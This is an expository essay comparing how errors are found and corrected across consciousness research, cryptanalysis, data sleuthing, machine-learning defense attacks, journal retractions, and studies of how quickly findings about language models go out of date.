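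The consortium showed pictures such as faces and letters to 256 people for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds and recorded their brain activity in three ways. Workspace theorists had predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. Integrated information theorists had predicted that areas at the back would stay synchronized for as long as the picture was visible. The second burst and the lasting synchrony were both mostly missing. Other predictions did better, because activity at the back tracked how long a picture stayed on the screen, and some information about the picture reached the front.

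The paper concluded that the results substantially challenged both theories, but neither side gave up its theory. Integrated information theorists emphasized the predictions that had come true and blamed the missing synchrony partly on the small number of electrodes recording from the relevant areas. Workspace theorists suggested that people may not have been fully conscious of the moment a picture vanished. Both groups blamed an auxiliary assumption. Agreeing beforehand helped by making the failures public and hard to deny, but it could not force anyone to say which assumption was wrong.

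Dhillon and Carlini did something similar in machine learning, after the fact, when they jointly corrected the faulty attack on Dhillon's defense. They needed no arbiter because they could settle the matter by measuring the defense's accuracy.

### Ciphers published to be attacked

Cryptographers expect attacks and often offer money for them. On July 5, 2022, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced its first selections of new encryption methods to withstand quantum computers. It kept SIKE, a method based on maps between elliptic curves, as a candidate for further study. Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, of KU Leuven in Belgium, broke SIKE before the end of the month.

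Two people who use SIKE each keep a secret map and publish some information about it, including where it sends certain points. Castryck and Decru showed that an attacker can reconstruct the secret map from where it sends those points, using a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997. The smallest proposed version was meant to be about as hard to break as guessing a 128-bit key, which has some 340 trillion trillion trillion possibilities. Their program recovered its key in about an hour on one processor core. In minutes, it also solved a reduced version for which Microsoft had offered $50,000. SIKE's designers accepted the result and declared it insecure.

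SIKE had survived several rounds of public review by experts who had every reason to look for flaws. Kani's theorem had been in print the whole time, but the people who studied SIKE had not seen its relevance. Even in cryptography, the field with the strongest tradition of attack, attackers can all miss the same weakness.

The RSA challenge tests a simpler assumption, that it is hard to find two prime numbers from their product alone. RSA encryption relies on this difficulty. In 1991 RSA Laboratories began publishing such products for anyone to factor, with cash prizes for some. It withdrew the prizes in 2007, but people have kept working on the list. Anyone can check an answer by multiplication. Finding that 8,051 is 83 × 97 is harder than confirming it, and the same is true of numbers with 270 digits.

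The largest number factored by 2020 was 829 bits long. In September 2026 the record was broken twice in 16 days, according to an article on PostQuantum.com, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number using the company's coding agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number using Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source programs to run on graphics processors and ran them on idle machines.

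Factoring an 896-bit number showed how much protection a key of a given length still provides, but it refuted no one, because nobody had claimed that a number of that size was safe. Weis concluded that 1,024-bit keys are now within reach of many organizations with large numbers of graphics processors. The September factorizations scaled up a known approach, and users can respond with longer keys, whereas Castryck and Decru had a new idea that made the method they attacked worthless. Attacks on defenses include both kinds, but a defense's developers cannot restore lost accuracy by changing one number, as users can restore security by lengthening a key.

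### Who consents and who stands accused

The table compares typical cases of the four practices.

| | Breaking a defense | Cryptanalysis | Data sleuthing | Adversarial collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the checker can see | Usually the model, its code and the test images | The full design, but not the secret key | Published tables and images, sometimes a data file | Everything, since both sides plan the study |
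| Does the target consent? | Seldom in advance, though many developers share code | Yes, designers ask for attacks | No | Yes, before the study starts |
| What counts as success | Altered inputs within the limit that fool the model | A recovered key or the factors of a number | A number, image or pattern that honest work is unlikely to produce | A result that contradicts a recorded prediction |
| What the finding concerns | The claim | The claim | The claim, and often the author's conduct | The theory |
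| Cost of a false accusation | A wrong entry in the literature until someone re-runs the attack | Small, since a wrong key does not work | A damaged career, and possibly a lawsuit | Small, since both sides check the work |

The last row will matter more as checking becomes cheaper. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, measured how often AI systems detect errors in economics papers about public policy. On papers with a single error, the detection rate rose from around 30 percent for the first reasoning models to 99 percent for the best system 18 months later, in July 2026. The rate was lower on papers with several errors, and the systems' confidence was too unreliable to show when a person still needed to check.

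A checker that catches nearly all fabricated data can still accuse many honest researchers. Suppose 20 of 1,000 papers contain fabricated data, and a checker flags 99 percent of those but also 2 percent of the honest ones. It will flag about 20 of each, so about half of the accused authors will have done nothing wrong. If a program wrongly reports that 20 defenses are broken, someone can correct all 20 reports in an afternoon by running the altered images through the models, but clearing 20 researchers may take a separate investigation for each.

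Breaking a defense is therefore closest to cryptanalysis in what it proves, since anyone can test an altered image or a recovered key. But defense authors have not usually agreed to be attacked. Some invite attacks, as Mądry and colleagues did when they released their models, but most submit their papers to conferences and learn of the attack from an email. In that respect they are more like the psychologists who heard from Brown and Heathers than the designers who entered SIKE in a public competition, and a few have been similarly reluctant to share their materials.

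An uninvited attacker can still ignore motives, which a sleuth often cannot. Readers of the posts about Gino wanted to know who had changed the data, because an honest mistake and a fabrication call for different responses. Someone deciding whether to use a defense does not need to make that distinction. The model that Carlini tested was just as easy to fool whether the developers of Sabre had released the wrong file, misunderstood their own test or misled the reviewers.

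## How long correction takes in each field

Carlini published his attacks on the Sabre defense two weeks before its developers were due to present it. The Data Colada bloggers published their evidence about Francesca Gino's 2011 paper on leadership fifteen years after it came out. These dates show only when someone published evidence of an error, so they aren't enough to conclude that machine learning corrects itself faster than psychology. Correction also requires specialists to stop believing the claim, and journals and users to act on it. These steps can be years apart and don't always happen in that order.

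### Time until someone shows the error

In his February 2020 post, Carlini dated the attacks on the ICLR 2018 defenses to at least two years earlier. The conference met at the end of April 2018, so Athalye and colleagues had broken most of the defenses they studied before the conference presentations. Tramèr and colleagues posted the first version of their study of thirteen defenses on February 19, 2020, after about two months of work. Some of these defenses came from ICLR 2020, which met in late April, and others had been public for up to about two years.

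The table compares these cases with tests in other fields and in other parts of machine learning.

| Claims | When they appeared | Public test | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenses at ICLR 2018 | Early 2018 | February 2018 | Weeks |
| Thirteen defenses | 2018 to 2020 | February 2020 | Weeks to about two years |
| Civil war prediction | 2016 | 2022 | Six years |
| Reinforcement learning algorithms | Up to six years before the test | 2021 | Up to six years |
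| 100 psychology studies | 2008 | 2015 | Seven years |
| 21 social science experiments | 2010 to 2015 | 2018 | Three to eight years |

Schaeffer and colleagues describe the 2021 study of reinforcement learning by Agarwal and colleagues as extremely valuable, but say the field had by then lost significant time and resources to an illusion of progress. Early criticism does not always find the error. Two published critiques of the civil war paper missed the leak that Kapoor and Narayanan later found.

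The delays depend heavily on which papers the checkers chose. Athalye and colleagues examined papers that a conference had just accepted, so any successful attack had to come soon afterward. The psychologists chose papers from a single year of journals, which were already several years old. The table shows how quickly a defense can be broken, but not how long a typical flawed defense lasts. For psychology, it does not show when an error was discovered, because a failed replication leaves open whether the original effect was real.

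Attacks can contain errors too, and those may take longer to find. In 2020, Dhillon and Carlini corrected the faulty 2018 attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning.

### Why attackers can work so fast

Released code saves most of the time, because attackers who have it don't need to rebuild the defense first.

Testing a defense also takes little time. Carlini recorded his screen while he broke one. He first ran a standard attack, and after 44 minutes he had confirmed that his result matched the paper's. He began building a stronger attack at 59 minutes, and at 72 minutes the defense's AUC had fallen to 0.40, which is worse than guessing. A psychologist who doubts an experiment has to recruit new participants, and a cancer biologist may need months to obtain the materials.

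An attack on an image classifier also has a clear criterion for success, so people seldom argue about the result. Nearly all the defense teams, who knew their defenses best, accepted the 2020 attacks before the paper came out. The psychologists' dispute of 2016, by contrast, ended with both sides still interpreting the same replications differently. Researchers may find it harder to agree on results in language model security because, as Rando and colleagues argue, its problems are less clearly defined.

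Only a few researchers attack new defenses. Carlini and his frequent co-authors know the usual mistakes, have the tools ready and follow the main conferences, so they can break a new defense within weeks of seeing it, but they can't attack them all. In 2020 Carlini estimated that the latest ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences had each received 50 to 100 defense papers, or 150 to 300 in total. He and three colleagues attacked thirteen in two months.

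By 2024 Carlini had broken over 30 published defenses and about a dozen unpublished ones. He wrote that hundreds or even thousands of people could now do this work, and that he was surprised not to see dozens of them racing to break each defense accepted at a top conference. He offered to buy dinner for anyone who sent him a sound break of a defense from one of four leading security conferences before he published his own. If only a few people still do this work, whether anyone finds an error in a defense depends partly on what interests them.

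### How long journals take to retract

A journal's most formal way to correct the record is a retraction, a notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper. Steen, Casadevall and Fang (2013), in *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?*, measured the delay for retracted articles in PubMed, the main index of medical research. Joëts and Mignon (2025), in *Slaying the Undead*, used a much larger sample of papers from all fields, published between 1923 and 2023. Three other studies each cover one subject: *Retractions in Rheumatology*, *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted*, on molecules that might help diagnose disease, and *Unraveling Retraction Dynamics in COVID-19 Research* (2024).

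| Retracted papers | Number | Time from publication to retraction |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed (Steen and colleagues) | 2,047 | 33 months on average |
| All fields (Joëts and Mignon) | 25,480 | 34 months on average |
| MicroRNA biomarkers | 789 | 22 months (median) |
| Rheumatology | about 380 | 18 months (median) |
| COVID-19 | not given here | 8 months on average |

The averages of 33 and 34 months are higher than the two medians partly because a few retractions take extremely long. *The long persistence of retracted 'zombie' papers* (2026), a blog post on the journal version of Joëts and Mignon's study, reports an average of 1,045 days with a standard deviation of 1,225. The slowest retraction took 81 years. Biomedical papers were retracted faster than those in the social sciences and humanities. Retractions for data problems took the longest, probably because someone has to redo an analysis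 to find them. COVID-19 papers may have been retracted faster because so many people were reading them closely.

These figures include both the time it took to find an error and the time the journal took to act. In the microRNA study, 40 of the papers had received a correction or an "expression of concern" (a notice that the journal has doubts) before they were retracted. The retraction typically came about nine months after the first notice, although one took more than six years.

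Retraction delays vary widely by publisher. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, analyzed 46,087 retractions and found median delays from 41 days at IEEE, an engineering society, to 1,568 days at PLoS, an open-access publisher. The median at the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) was 189 days, but 98.3 percent of ACM's 354 retractions relate to one incident, so its median mostly reflects that incident.

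ACM's digital library dates from 1997, but ACM first retracted a paper in 2020. It calls its threshold for retraction "extremely high". Oppenlaender found that ACM had retracted no papers for several of the reasons most common elsewhere, including plagiarism and concerns about data. ACM also moves some works to an archive that the public can't see, so outsiders can't check how many errors it has handled that way.

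A retraction does not reach everyone who relies on the paper. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) tracked 762 citations of retracted papers. Half were still uncorrected after 1,344 days (about 3.7 years). The median time to correction was 228 days in the physical sciences and 2,720 days (more than seven years) in the life sciences.

### Errors that leave no date

Studies of retraction times include only errors that someone has found, which can make correction look faster than it is, especially for recent papers. Palmer's *Retractions Occurring More Quickly* reports that Steen and colleagues found an average delay before retraction of 49.82 months before 2002 and 23.82 months since. Steen and colleagues cautioned that some recent papers that needed retracting might not have been found yet.

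Suppose journals take from one to six years to retract a flawed paper, with each whole number of years equally likely, so that the average is 3.5 years. Someone who studies papers published two years ago will find only the retractions that took one or two years, which average 1.5 years. Retraction will seem to have become more than twice as fast, although nothing has changed.

The Wikipedia study avoided this problem with the Kaplan-Meier method, which also counts the cases that nobody has corrected yet. Let $n_i$ be the number of uncorrected cases still under observation just before time $t_i$, and $d_i$ the number that someone corrects at that time. The estimated share still uncorrected at time *t* is

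$$S(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\Big(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\Big).$$

In an invented example, attackers break one defense after two months and another after five, while a third is still unbroken after three months and a fourth after three years. The two broken defenses lasted 3.5 months on average, which suggests that defenses fail quickly, but this average leaves out the two unbroken ones. The Kaplan-Meier estimate includes every defense for as long as it has been observed. One of the four is broken at two months, so the estimate is that 3/4 of defenses are still unbroken. Only two defenses have been observed for five months, and one of them is broken at that point, so the estimate falls to 3/4 × 1/2, or about 38 percent.

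Even this method would mislead for real defenses, because it would count the fourth one as having survived three years of attacks when perhaps nobody had tried to break it. The starting date is clear for Wikipedia citations, because editors can correct one only once a journal has retracted the paper. A fair calculation for defenses would need the date and quality of every serious attempt to break them, including the failed attempts, which researchers seldom publish. Without such a record, the dated breaks show that some defenses fail within weeks, but not how long a defense typically lasts.

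### Citations after a failed replication

Researchers may keep relying on a finding after someone has shown a problem with it. In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) studied citations to 80 papers from three replication projects, which covered psychology, economics, and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. Papers that failed to replicate had on average about 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more per year.

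After the replication results were published, the gap narrowed by about one citation per year, which is too little to distinguish from chance. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also read a large sample of the later papers that cited a failed finding, and only 12 percent mentioned the failure. The share for psychology was 10 percent in 2016, 8 percent in 2017, 21 percent in 2018 and 7 percent in 2019, so awareness did not clearly grow. However, the data end in 2019, only a year after the *Nature* and *Science* results appeared.

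A citation is an imperfect sign that an author believes a paper's findings. The author may cite the paper for its method or because it started a line of research. An author may also reasonably still believe in an effect after one failed replication, though readers would want to know about the failure.

Specialists may also have doubted some of these findings from the start. Before the replications, experts bet on which studies would replicate and predicted the results fairly well. The studies they trusted less had more citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may accept weaker evidence for more interesting results, although their data can't show that this is the cause. If they are right, people kept citing some claims without looking closely, even though experts who could have warned them had doubts.

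Retraction seems to reduce citations more than a failed replication does. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy note that researchers cite a paper significantly less after a journal retracts it. Part of the difference may be that retracted papers often have worse faults than papers that failed to replicate, but a retraction notice is also much easier to find than a replication published elsewhere.

In machine learning, doubts about a well-known paper can be hard to find. Schaeffer and colleagues point to a 2014 paper on turning documents into lists of numbers, which has nearly 14,000 citations. One of its two authors has publicly said that the other's results were not reproducible, but a reader would have to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet. People can also miss corrections to defenses, even when they are easy to find, as with the 2026 survey that still ranked MeanSparse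 first on CIFAR-10.

### False claims and outdated claims

Claims about language models can stop being true without anyone having made a mistake. In 2023 Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and found that 55 percent of the works it cited did not exist. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, sent the same prompts to recent models and found that they rarely invent citations, though some still do.

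Queen and Zou repeated 50 widely cited findings in this way on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend to the size of the effect by model release date and compared the trend's value on September 30, 2026 with the effect in the original paper. They called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained. The finding on invented citations would expire once the trend fell to 11 percent, if the effect is simply the share of citations that are invented.

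| Outcome | Findings | Share | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% | Failing to count letters, inventing citations, giving up a correct answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% | Social biases, jailbreaks, prompt injection |
| Persisted | 8 | 16% | Mostly preferences and judgments |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% | Judge models favoring their own output, praise that follows the user's preference, uneven random numbers |

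Most of the findings had expired or weakened substantially within 15 months of publication. They were widely cited, and many report an embarrassing failure that developers have a strong reason to fix, so less prominent findings may last longer. The classification is based on the trend across models, so an expired effect can still be strong in a particular model.

An expired finding was true when it was published, but the claim for a broken defense was already false. If GPT-3.5 really did invent 55 percent of its citations, the 2023 result is still correct about GPT-3.5. A defended image classifier is a fixed file, so its robust accuracy does not change over time. If a new attack in 2026 reduces a 2020 defense's robust accuracy to zero, the defense was just as vulnerable in 2020, and the published claim was false from the start. The only claim about a defense that can be true at publication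 and later go out of date is that it holds the record.

The wording of a claim can blur this distinction. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 records, gives the example "large language models achieve 68%", which turns a result about certain models into a present-tense claim about a changing population of models. Such a sentence may have been false even when it was written, because read literally it covers models that nobody tested. The audit uses the term "claim currency" for how well the evidence still supports a conclusion after the models have changed. A ranking of models may lose its currency with the next release, while a finding about whether students trust chatbots may stay useful much longer.

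To find out whether an old result was wrong when published or has since become outdated, someone has to rerun the test on the original model, which is often impossible. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), a study of how consistently models describe the structure of a prompt, lists fifteen models, and ten of them could no longer be queried by August 17, 2026. An error in such a study might never be corrected because nobody can demonstrate it. Defense authors who release their model's weights avoid this problem as long as the old software runs.

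Slow publication adds to the delay. One record in the audit of 40 appeared three days after acceptance, but the newest model it had tested was already about 287 days old. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a blog post on Queen and Zou's study, Turner (2026) describes an April 2026 article reporting that doctoral students outperform generative AI on certain exam questions. The researchers had tested only GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as they acknowledge in their discussion. Turner advises researchers to post such results before peer review. That would get them to readers sooner, but it would also remove a check on errors and would not help with results that were wrong from the start.

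### Channels for correction in machine learning

Machine learning researchers publish most of their work at conferences, which have few ways to correct it. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the largest conferences generally have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper after acceptance and no procedure for attaching a correction. Unlike journals, conferences cannot force a retraction, and authors rarely withdraw a paper voluntarily, even when they admit a mistake.

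Critics therefore use other outlets. ICLR allows public comments on its review website, but Schaeffer and colleagues say few people see them. An article in *Distill*, a respected online journal, disputed a well-known 2019 paper on adversarial examples but has 2 percent as many citations as the paper. Other critics write blog posts, as Carlini did about Sabre. Criticized authors can dismiss a post because it has not been peer reviewed and their own paper has. The lack of review also means that a false accusation can harm researchers whose work is sound.

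In 2025 Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track, with peer review and the same prestige as other papers. Researchers could submit critiques of other people's work or their own, and the criticized paper's authors would take part in the review. They think this is more practical than trying to catch every error before publication, because reviewers have only a few weeks and NeurIPS received over 27,000 submissions in 2025, about ten times as many as a decade earlier. They chose "refutations" over "reproducibility" so that the track would also cover wrong conclusions drawn from reproducible results. They acknowledge that their case relies partly on anecdotes and personal experience, because little published evidence exists on what happens to critiques.

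The proposal was on the program at NeurIPS that year. The conference has since adopted something narrower. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge will be an official track at NeurIPS 2026. Joelle Pineau started the challenge at ICLR in 2018 as an invitation to reproduce published results, and the organizers welcome failed reproductions as well as successful ones.

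NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* requires a study to first pass review at *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal that accepts papers all year. For the 2026 track, the journal's decision had to arrive by September 30. The studies appear in the journal's proceedings, not the conference's, and may examine only work published since 2025.

That last rule would exclude a study like the one by Agarwal and colleagues, which covered algorithms up to six years old. A new attack on a defense might not fit either, because the call is for papers whose central focus is reproducibility, and the attacker usually confirms the published number before showing that a better attack gives a lower one. The call does allow studies of whether a claim generalizes, so an attacker could try submitting under that heading. But it has no rule for marking the original paper, so someone who downloads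 a refuted paper from the proceedings may still find no sign that anything is wrong with it.
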